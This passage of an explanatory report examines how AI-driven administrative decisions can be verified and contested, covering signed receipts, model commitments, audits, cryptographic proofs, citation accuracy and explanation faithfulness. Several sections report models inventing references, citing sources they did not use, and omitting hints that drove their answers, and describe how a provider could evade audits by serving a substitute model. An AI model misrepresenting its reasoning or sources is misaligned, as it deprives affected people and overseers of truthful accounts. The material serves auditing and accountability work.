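Another approach, measured in *No Decision Without a Record*, is for software to block an action until it has safely stored the record of it. A housing system built this way would not issue a refusal letter before saving the decision record. This would prevent crashes from leaving gaps in the record, but an official could still leave one by typing the letter in a word processor.

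### Receipts in the other party's hands

Omissions are riskier for the agency if the applicant has her own evidence. Suppose the refusal letter comes with a receipt that contains the hash of the decision record, the time, and a promise to add the record to a public log within a day. The agency signs the receipt with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the record is not in the log after a day, the applicant can use the receipt to prove that the agency broke its promise.

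Certificate Transparency already works this way. It is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Each log's operator signs a promise to include each certificate within a set time, and later audits expose broken promises.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the recipient of an AI agent's action sign the receipt. When the agency's software requests one month of income data from the tax office, the tax office would sign for that request, so the agency could not later claim to have requested a whole year. In the river negotiation, the AI mediator's operator could sign each proposal it sends and each province could sign for what it receives, so that neither could plausibly deny the exchange.

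Receipts cannot rule out omissions. A person who never gets one has no evidence to present, although she may notice that it is missing. *Notarized Agents* also points out that someone who asks a log for all the receipts in her case cannot tell whether the operator has held some back. She can download the whole log and search it herself, which takes a lot of resources, or the parties can send every receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding one requires all the operators to collude.

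### Committing to a model

The housing record names eligibility model 3.2, but an outsider cannot tell whether this model produced the score. This doubt is realistic when a vendor runs the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites tests by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, a family of models with public weights, produced outputs that did not statistically match those of the original models. *DiFR* (2025) cites tests of another public model, Kimi K2, in which tool use at some providers was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version.

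These differences can arise without fraud. Many providers save money by storing a model's numbers at lower precision, which is called quantization, and software bugs can also change outputs. But if an agency tested one model for bias and its vendor runs another, the test is only weak evidence about whether the decisions are biased.

A provider can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, the numbers that training produced, on the day the model enters service. To link each answer to that model, the provider must also commit, when it gives the answer, to some of the internal values the model computed during that run. If an auditor later selects the answer for checking, the provider reveals those values, and the auditor checks that they fit the committed model.

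A provider has to commit to its model's internal values before it knows what the auditor will ask. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes how a provider can cheat an earlier method that requests those values only after the answer. The provider serves users from a substitute model and runs the advertised one only for the auditor. If it has to commit in advance, it can commit to the substitute's values, which exposed all 17 kinds of substitute that Liu tested on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Or it can run the advertised model as well, but then it saves only about 3% of the running time.

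This deters a provider that cheats to save money, but an agency that wanted to refuse a particular applicant might be willing to pay to run two models. Liu acknowledges that the commitment alone does not prove that the values came from the run that produced the answer.

### Rerunning the model

The simplest check is to run the model again on the same input. As with Mahale's replays, the record must include the settings and random numbers used in the original run. Even then, the output may differ if the computer adds numbers in a different order, because it rounds after each addition. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

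AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together. Because the chips round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. This can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Repeated runs under fixed conditions matched to the last bit, except with certain compressed models whose software adds numbers in no fixed order. For an exact rerun, the provider has to record:

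- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format it used
- how it divided the work among chips
- the versions of the software
- how many requests it processed together at each step

The checker does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a small language model.

If the provider did not record these details, a checker can still look for an approximate match. The method in *DiFR* allows for rounding noise and, after 300 output tokens (words or word fragments), detects a model cut to 4-bit precision almost without error. But any tolerance for noise also lets a dishonest provider make some changes without being detected.

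A rerun can use far fewer computing resources than the original run because the checker already has the finished answer and can process all its words at once instead of generating them one by one. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at about 1% of the resources used in the original run. But the checker needs the weights and the applicant's data, so a vendor with a secret model will accept only a checker it trusts. Wang and colleagues spread the task over many checkers, which requires trusting that most of them are honest.

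The housing agency's model has about twenty inputs and is tiny compared with a chatbot. If the agency has kept version 3.2 and the inputs, an exact rerun should take almost no computing power. A customer whose provider refuses to cooperate at all can still compare the returned text with text from the genuine model, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does, but this gives weaker evidence than a check with commitments.

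### Random audits

An auditor does not need to check every answer. Suppose a provider uses a substitute model for a share *p* of its answers. A randomly chosen answer is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen answers are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one substitute is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of answers are misreported, 59 random audits have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of catching at least one. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 audits work about as well for ten million answers as for ten thousand. Cankaya proposes the same calculation for checking agreements between rival states on AI development, where a party might cheat only if it expects to escape detection. If a state misreported one computation in 1,000, 3,200 audits would have a 96% chance of catching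 it.

The calculation assumes that an audit always recognises a substitute. If it does so only with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, measured such rates for an auditing system that works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. With each answer, it commits to the logits, the scores the model gave to possible next words.
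3. The auditor sends questions while posing as an ordinary user, and reveals itself only after the answers arrive.
4. The provider recomputes the logits with the committed model, following the same choice of words, and proves how far they lie from the ones it committed to.

Rounding in honest runs produces small distances. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the distance exceeded a set threshold at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% when the provider used lower precision and 11% when it used a smaller model. The auditor flags only extreme cases to avoid accusing honest providers. It caught between 42% and 99% of individual answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3–10.3% of those from a lower-precision version. At the lowest detection rates, the auditor would need 142 audits instead of 59 to catch a smaller model, and about 4,600 to catch lower precision.

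The provider loses 0.3–1.0% of its throughput, and each audited answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. The system's design needs no trusted hardware, as Guo and colleagues say, but their prototype runs the proofs inside a secure Intel processor. They also assume a provider that cheats for profit on at least a tenth of requests.

A sample this small is little use to an individual applicant. If the agency falsified one decision out of 100,000, 59 random audits would have about a 0.06% chance of including it. The applicant needs a right to have her own case audited, which is technically possible because the provider makes a commitment for every answer. The design lets the provider delete the underlying values after a set period, so that period must extend beyond the appeal deadline.

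### Proofs without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a checker that they did a computation correctly without revealing the secret data used in it. A vendor could use one to prove that the model whose hash it published turned a given input into a given output, while keeping the model's weights secret.

Cryptographic proofs of a language model's run are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check it. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version, whose ordinary run took about 10 seconds. A wait of several minutes might be acceptable for one contested benefit decision, but hardly for every reply from a busy chatbot.

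TensorCommitments is faster but less certain. The provider commits to the model's internal values in a structure similar to a Merkle tree, and the checker chooses some of those values to test against the weights. This added 0.97% to the provider's running time on the 13-billion-parameter model and detected 96% of attacks. TOPLOC, in which the checker reruns the model, detected 83% and needed 71 gigabytes of the checker's GPU memory.

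The method of Baser and colleagues requires trusting whoever generates its secret numbers at the start to destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The checker also needs the model's weights, so this version does not keep a commercial model secret from the checker.

Simpler statements are much quicker to prove. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, built software agents that bargain over prices. Each offer carries a zero-knowledge proof that it lies within the secret limits set by the agent's owner. The proof takes 80 milliseconds on a fast device. It does not show that the offer is fair or that the owner's limits are sensible.

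### Hardware that vouches for its software

Some processors support hardware attestation. They can run a program in a protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider compares that hash with the hash of the software the agency promised to run.

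Confidential computing slows a model only slightly if engineers set it up well. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with unadapted standard software.

Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead. Attackers have found ways to infer secrets from such processors, for instance by timing their operations. The signed hash also has to cover the model file, or the agency could load different weights into approved software. A state may also refuse to rely on a chip made in its rival's country, whatever the measurements show.

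| Method | Extra cost | What the checker sees of the model | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | About 1% of the original run per answer checked | All the weights | Whoever does the rerun |
| Random audits with committed logits | Up to 1% of throughput, plus slow proofs for audited answers | A hash and the measured distances | The auditor and, in the prototype, the chip maker |
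| TensorCommitments | About 1% for the provider | The weights and sampled internal values | Whoever generated the secret numbers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes per answer | A hash | The cryptography and, in some systems, whoever ran the setup |
| Hardware attestation | 1–8% if well configured | A hash | The chip maker |

If a model's weights are public, rerunning it is probably the best choice, because there are no secrets to protect and each side can appoint its own checker. If the weights are secret, random audits can monitor the vendor's general conduct with little computation, and zero-knowledge proofs can be reserved for the few answers that someone contests.

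### When every check passes

The housing refusal could pass all these tests and still be based on one unusual month's pay. A signature on an input shows who supplied it, not that it is true or representative. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues had a program change a failed software test result to a pass before the model received it. The outside log of the model's messages accurately recorded the false result, and only a separate log of how the test process had ended revealed that it was false. A check on the model run also cannot show that the committed model is unbiased.

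The applicant's complaint about the payslips is easier to resolve. If she has a receipt from April, a tribunal can see that the June version of the record does not match it and demand the original, which shows that the officer did not open the payslips. If the agency cannot produce a record that matches the hash on her receipt, the tribunal can establish that failure but not what the original contained.

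## Whether citations and explanations show where an output came from

Suppose the housing agency uses a language model to draft its refusal letters. The checks on records and model runs can prove that a particular model wrote a particular letter, but they can't show where a sentence in it came from. The applicant has to rely on the letter's cited sources and stated reasons for that.

A cited source may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim even though the system never used it. Anyone can check whether a source exists, and a careful reader can judge whether it supports the claim. To find out whether the system used it, someone usually has to run the system again with something changed.

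### How a system attaches citations

Most systems that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant text and the model then writes an answer from it. Each step can go wrong:

1. Software splits the benefit rules, the guidance and the applicant's file into short passages. The split may separate a rule from its exception.
2. A search program picks the passages that best match the question, often about five. It may miss the one on averaging irregular pay.
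3. The software puts these passages, with numbers, into the model's prompt. The model may still answer from memory, meaning from patterns that training left in its weights.
4. The model writes the answer and adds a passage number after each sentence. It generates the number in the same way as the words, so the number need not point to the passage that influenced the sentence.

Other systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls these citations unfaithful by design, because they cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

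### Sources that do not exist

Even models with web search cite pages that have never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more than 220,000 web addresses cited by commercial models. In its comparison of ten models and agents, 5–18% of the addresses did not work. For 3–13%, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, also had no copy, so the page had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed.

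These errors are fairly easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their own citations, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 4.9–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or charged for access.

Models without web search do much worse. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found invented references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the time.

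Invented references have also appeared in official reports. In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a review of Australia's system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. A welfare academic noticed errors in the references and told a journalist. Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, confirmed that two works listed under her name did not exist.

The journalist's enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, also mentioned a real article that Deloitte had cited under a false title. Deloitte had used it to support a point about software design, but according to the enquiry, the article argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

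Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance that the errors arose at the end of the project. Staff had asked AI tools to complete and format the source list and draft citations. They had also used AI to shorten the summary of a court case. They reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors.

Deloitte maintained that its findings were unaffected. It refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. In its letter listing the corrections, Deloitte mentioned a new note about AI used to analyse computer code, but no note about the AI that had handled the citations. A reader of the corrected report could therefore learn only about the AI use that the department had approved, and not the one that caused the problems.

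In February 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø put a plan for fewer and larger schools out for consultation, with a report on the research behind it. According to PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), the working group had ChatGPT summarise a text on school size and then asked it to name sources. Seven of the sources in the report were invented.

A commenter on the working draft had asked whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody settled the question. Managers received the documents on a Friday, and staff presented the plan to heads of unit the following Monday. University employees found the errors when they checked the references while preparing their response to the consultation, and the municipality halted the process.

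In both cases, outsiders who knew the field found errors that internal reviewers had missed. Looking up every reference before publication would have exposed the invented works, but not Deloitte's misuse of a real article.

### Sources that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130. Software extracted each cited claim and fetched the page it cited, and an AI judge decided whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

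More searching reduced the share of claims that were supported, even though the links still worked and the linked pages were still relevant. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The method may exaggerate the problem. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. Newer models may also do better. Still, *DeepTRACE* (2025), an earlier audit of public search tools, found a similar citation accuracy of 40–68% for three AI search engines.

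These results suggest that an official who clicks a link and sees a page about housing benefit has checked very little. To check the citation, the official has to find the sentence that sets the income limit at 1,500.

### Sources the system did not use

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to support that answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and causally influenced it.

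An answer from the model's memory does the reader little harm while it matches the cited source, but it can be wrong once the source changes. If the government raises the income limit from 1,500 to 1,700, a model trained on years of old guidance may still write 1,500 and cite the new rule.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) simulated such changes using numbers, usually dates, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced each number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, it had probably answered from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

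The rate depends on how implausible the replacement is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. More usefully, in about a quarter of all cases the largest model reported both the number in the passage and the original, and objected that the source looked wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also tested standard software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It was no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. They attribute this to post-rationalization, but the software was also weak, because it did not detect that the altered passages contradicted those claims. In ordinary use, where the model's memory and the passage agree, even a perfect check of support could not show which one a claim came from.

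Another test adds words to a document instead of replacing them. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

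On two of the three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved in this way, compared with 9% on the third set and 3% on questions based on other web pages. This shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't show that the model used the sources whose citations did not move.

The study also shows why such tests need a control. In one version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 79–90% of the new answers, but it had cited it in 100% of the answers without the planted words, so planting them did not raise the citation rate.

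### Tracing a clause to a contribution

When an AI mediator drafts an agreement from many participants' submissions, they may want to know whose submissions influenced which clause. Suppose the mediator for the two provinces has collected submissions from 200 farmers, towns and fishing groups. Its draft includes a promise to release extra water during the spring fish run, which one fishing cooperative had requested.

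*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a way to test whether part of a draft came from a particular submission. Software splits the draft into clauses of 10–25 tokens and scores how closely each clause matches each submission. Because a close match may be a coincidence, the software then removes the suspected source and generates the text again. Zaghouani estimates that regenerating the text adds 50–60% overhead to tracing by similarity alone, but has not yet tested the method.

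A single new draft would prove little, because a model can write something different each time. The operator therefore generates 20 drafts with the cooperative's submission and 20 without it, and keeps everything else the same. Say the clause appears in 18 of the first 20 and 5 of the second:

18/20 − 5/20 = 90% − 25% = 65 percentage points

With so few drafts, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 81 points. But if the submission made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The operator can conclude that including the cooperative's request made the clause much more likely with this model, these instructions and these other submissions.

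The result is less informative about the draft the provinces actually received. If the submission never makes the clause less likely, then of every 18 drafts that contain the clause, about 5 would have contained it anyway and about 13 contain it because of the submission. Nobody can tell from these counts which kind the provinces have. The counts also don't explain why 5 drafts written without the submission still contained the clause, which may have come from other submissions or from the model's training.

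A small difference doesn't show that a source had no influence, either. If two cooperatives had made the same request, removing either submission might leave the clause in 18 of 20 drafts, and both would seem irrelevant. The operator would have to remove both at once to see their effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents that duplicate each other's work.

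There is also a cheaper test that keeps the original draft and compares the probability the model assigns to it with and without the source. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score as a difference of logarithms:

*s* = log *p*(text | all sources) − log *p*(text | all sources but one)

If removing a submission cut the probability of a clause from 0.9 to 0.25, the score would be about 1.28 (using natural logarithms). Calculating the score requires the model's probabilities, which providers of leading commercial models often don't give.

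Abbas and colleagues found that removal tests were poor at showing whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. Removing a source shows how much it contributed, but the model may be able to produce the same text without it. To trace a specific detail, changing that detail in the source works better. If the cooperative asked for six weeks of extra water, the operator can change "six" to "nine" in the cooperative's submission and generate new drafts. If those drafts promise nine weeks, the number came from the submission.

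Even a clear result would not show that the clause represents the cooperative fairly. The cooperative's members would have to judge that and, if necessary, challenge the clause.

### Whether stated reasons name what influenced the answer

Researchers test a model's explanations in a similar way, by adding an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In the version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a line saying that a Stanford professor favours an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete.

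Models often don't acknowledge hints they were given. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also reports that a keyword search of text from open-weight reasoning models found that 87.5% of the working acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An agency that stored only the final answers would lose most of that evidence.

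*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, though the study used only one type of hint.

Counting mentions is a crude measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a model may mention the professor while checking an answer it reached some other way. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right up to a point, because an account can describe real steps and still omit one influence. But the omitted influence may be the one that matters to someone who wants to contest the answer.

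Another method tests whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning steps. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes making a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and checking whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same whichever step researchers target, the stated reasoning probably did not produce it.

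### What an unfaithful explanation costs in an appeal

The housing applicant's file might contain a remark from an earlier caseworker, "looks like a refusal to me". The remark could influence the model much as the professor's opinion does in the experiments, leading it to recommend refusal. The letter it drafts could still give her income as the only reason.

The applicant spends her month for appealing on collecting a year of payslips, and proves that she normally earns 1,300. The agency accepts this and runs her file through the model again. The remark that caused the first refusal is still in the file, so the model recommends refusal again, this time giving a missing tenancy document as the reason. Other applicants with similar remarks in their files have no reason to suspect those remarks.

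An unfaithful explanation can also stop someone from appealing. The applicant did receive 2,100 in March, so she may see that the figure is accurate and give up. If she learned of the remark, she could ask the agency to run the file several times with and without it. But the letter gives her no reason to ask, so she would first need to see the file.

### Reasons that did not cause the decision

One could reply that causes matter less than this suggests, because a decision can be justified by reasons that did not cause it. If the applicant really earned 2,100 every month, she would be over the limit, and the refusal would be correct whatever the caseworker had written. Human officials also sometimes start with a hunch and find the rule afterwards. Someone who only wants to know the current income limit needs a citation that supports the figure, and doesn't need to know how the model produced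 it.

PwC's evaluation of the Tromsø case relies on this kind of reasoning. The municipal council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools, so PwC concluded that the invented research had not affected the proposal.

The reply works best when a rule and the facts allow only one answer. When officials have discretion, the same facts may justify either outcome, and the person affected has good reason to ask why officials chose one over the other. PwC also found that the Tromsø documents did not show how the planners had weighed the council's principles. The 2021 decision therefore justifies the general direction of the plan better than the closure of any particular school.

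The 2021 decision also did not help people who had tried to follow the argument. The head of the parents' council at one school said that parents had long been trying to understand the report's factual basis, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. If that basis was false, that would explain why they had not understood it. In April 2026, Tromsø municipality (2026) invited bids for a new study of its nursery and school structure.

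## What a person needs in order to challenge an output

The reason given for a decision can name its real cause and still be too vague to challenge. Suppose a city council requires 12 months' experience for a job in its care homes. A man applies with 14 months' experience, 10 months at one nursing home and then 4 at another. The council's software imports only his latest job, so his file shows 4 months. The software recommends refusal, and a recruiter follows the recommendation.

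What he can do next depends on what the council tells him:

- "We considered employment information." This gives him nothing to check.
- "You do not have enough relevant experience." He may assume that the council regards nursing homes as irrelevant, and write a letter arguing a point nobody disputes.
- "Our records show 4 months' experience, and the job requires 12." He sees the mistake at once.
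- "Our records show 4 months, at Oak House, from January to April." He also sees which job is missing and which contract to send.

The case builds on an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026 on draft rules for automated decisions in Colorado. Thornhill asks for reasons specific to each decision, including both the factors that produced the system's output and the institution's own reasons for acting on it, since a recruiter may follow a recommendation for reasons that played no part in producing it.

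### Five kinds of grounds

The missing job is an error in the data. If the facts were different, the applicant would need another ground and other information.

| Ground | Possible objection | What he needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The file leaves out ten months at another nursing home. | The recorded figure and the jobs behind it |
| Misapplied rule | The rule covers all care work, but the software counted only work in hospitals. | The wording of the rule and the way the software counts |
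| Unsound inference | He has only 4 months, but the council wrongly concluded from this that he cannot work unsupervised. | The conclusion and the evidence for it |
| Unlawful or unfair rule | The rule counts only unbroken employment, which shuts out people who took parental leave. | The purpose of the rule and its effect on different groups |
| Missing authority | The recruiter raised the minimum from 6 months to 12 without approval. | Who set the minimum, and under what power |

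He needs only two contracts to prove the data error, but to show that the rule shuts out parents, he would need figures about other applicants, which he cannot collect alone. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) argues that fairness should include a person's right to obtain information about decisions that affect them and to use it against discrimination.

### Recourse and contestability, formally

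Recourse, which takes the refusal as correct, would have the man stay in his present job and apply again in eight months, when the file would show 12 months and he would really have 22. To define when he can contest the refusal as wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions:

- The *normatively correct* decision depends on the fact that the council cares about but cannot observe. Let *y* be 1 if the man would do the job well and 0 if he would not. The normatively correct decision is *y*, where 1 means an interview and 0 a refusal.
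- The *epistemically correct* decision depends on his true features, *x*. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those features would do well, and τ is the council's cut-off, the decision is 1 when *p*(*x*) > τ and 0 otherwise.
- The *actual* decision depends on the recorded features, *x*′, and the model's estimate, *q*. It is 1 when *q*(*x*′) > τ and 0 otherwise.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *y*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the person's true features warrant.

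One of their theorems applies to the case of the missing job. The 12-month minimum can be treated as a very simple model that gives 1 for 12 months or more and 0 for less, assuming the man meets every other requirement. If the model is correct when its inputs are true, the correct output for 14 months is 1. The council entered 4 and got a 0, so the refusal is epistemically contestable once he proves the 14 months. If the council replied that its model may be wrong about people with 14 months, it would be doubting the rule it applies to everyone.

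Freiesleben and colleagues identify two other kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about a person. Suppose the council replaces its fixed minimum with a trained model. Its developers train 100 versions by the same process, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 versions refuse the man while 30 offer him an interview. If he deserves an interview, 70% of the versions are wrong about him, and if he does not, 30% are. In general:

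probability of error ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

A version picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him. This figure shows how arbitrary the process is, but not how likely it is that his particular refusal was wrong. The theorem also assumes correct data. With the incorrect 4 months in the file, all 100 versions might refuse him, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that he had no case.

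The other kind is *overruling evidence*, which concerns something the model never considered. If the man really had only 4 months' experience, he might show that he had cared for his disabled father for six years. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision-makers should take such evidence into account, and offer a proof that using more evidence does not make ideal models wrong more often on average.

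The proof counts both kinds of error equally, which suits a cut-off of 0.5 but not every other cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and 100 applicants each have a 62% chance of doing well. The council interviews them all and expects 38 mistakes. New evidence splits them into 50 people with a 65% chance and 50 with a 59% chance. The council refuses the 50 with the lower chance, and the expected number of mistakes rises to 47 (17.5 unsuitable people accepted and 29.5 suitable people refused). The extra evidence is still worth having if the council considers a bad hire worse than a missed good one, as a cut-off above 0.5 implies.

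Providing all this evidence requires an organisation to train extra models and have staff answer every submission, and letting people query a model may expose company secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Their definitions also hold the council only to its own principles, so they help the man show that the council misjudged him by its own rule, but not that the rule is unfair.

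### How far counterfactual explanations go

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. "You would have got an interview with 12 months' experience" would alert the man to the error, because he has 14. "You would have got an interview with a nursing diploma" may be equally true, but it would lead him to study for one instead. The decision-maker usually chooses which explanation to give, and may choose the one least likely to cause trouble.

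Huang and Grote claim that such explanations are a poor basis for a challenge without further support, and test this on three kinds of error. For data errors, they recommend that organisations ask people to confirm what is on file. They are too optimistic in writing that this guarantees finding any input error. The man also needs to see the calculated figure, because if the council's file listed both nursing homes but its software added up only the latest contract, he could confirm every entry and still miss the mistake.

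Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging discrimination. "You would have got an interview if you were white" may be sufficient grounds by itself. But showing that a change in one characteristic would make no difference cannot rule discrimination out. A system might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if she were a white man. With *k* protected characteristics and one alternative to test for each, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five.

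Their remaining test concerns a model that is accurate overall but wrong about an unusual person. In the example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a strong argument against the prediction, if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

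Freiesleben and colleagues establish a more general limit. They trained a model on data about 1,000 German loan applicants and let it overfit, so it learned quirks of the data. The model refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserved the same answer, one of the answers was wrong, but the mistake might have been the acceptance rather than the refusal.

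For example, suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.5, and its model doubles any true probability below 0.5. Someone with a true probability of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. Someone at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is mistakenly given a loan. The counterfactual reveals this mistake close to the refused applicant, even though the refusal itself was right.

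Similar proofs exist for two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a straight-line approximation to the model around one case to show which way each feature pushes the result. Anchors looks for conditions that keep the decision the same in nearby cases. Either method can expose a flaw in how the model handles nearby cases without showing that the decision itself is wrong.

That standard is demanding because it requires enough evidence to overturn the decision, whereas Huang and Grote require only enough to trigger a review. The anomaly of the larger loan would not prove that the applicant deserved the smaller one, but it would be a good reason to review the decision. The pessimism is therefore most convincing when applied to a single explanation chosen by the organisation that made the decision.

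### Justification

Henin and Le Métayer distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached a result, from a justification, which appeals to a norm outside the system to show that the result is good. "The software counted 4 months" is an explanation. A justification might be: "New staff work alone at night, so our rules require 12 months' experience, and you have 4." The man can now dispute whether new staff work alone, whether the rules require 12 months, and whether he has only 4.

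*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's age. Citing age may accurately explain the refusal, but it does not show that the refusal was lawful. To show that, the bank would have to add, for instance, that its policy requires borrowers to repay before they retire. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps a person contest it more than access to the algorithm's inner workings does.

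Henin and Le Métayer also designed a tool, Algocate, that generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues object that it requires a complete logical statement of the relevant norms and a ranking of the strength of different arguments. The council could probably write out its experience rule this way, but it could hardly write out everything that makes someone suitable for care work. A good justification also doesn't prove that its reasons caused the decision, because explanations can be unfaithful.

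### A right to test the system

The man could also test the system himself instead of relying on an explanation chosen by the council. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving people 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test copy of the system. They could then change the inputs and see how the score changed. The organisation would have to provide the version that made the decision, but would not have to reveal its internal workings.

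If the man changes 4 months to 14 and the refusal becomes an interview, he knows the missing job decided the outcome. He still needs the contracts to prove he had that job. To look for discrimination, he can also keep the 4 months and change his age or name.

In Stewart's example, an employer's system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, but she would not automatically get the job. Stewart would also allow an appeal if a change moved an applicant's ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or if at least three changes fitted a known pattern of discrimination. Regulators could adjust these numbers.

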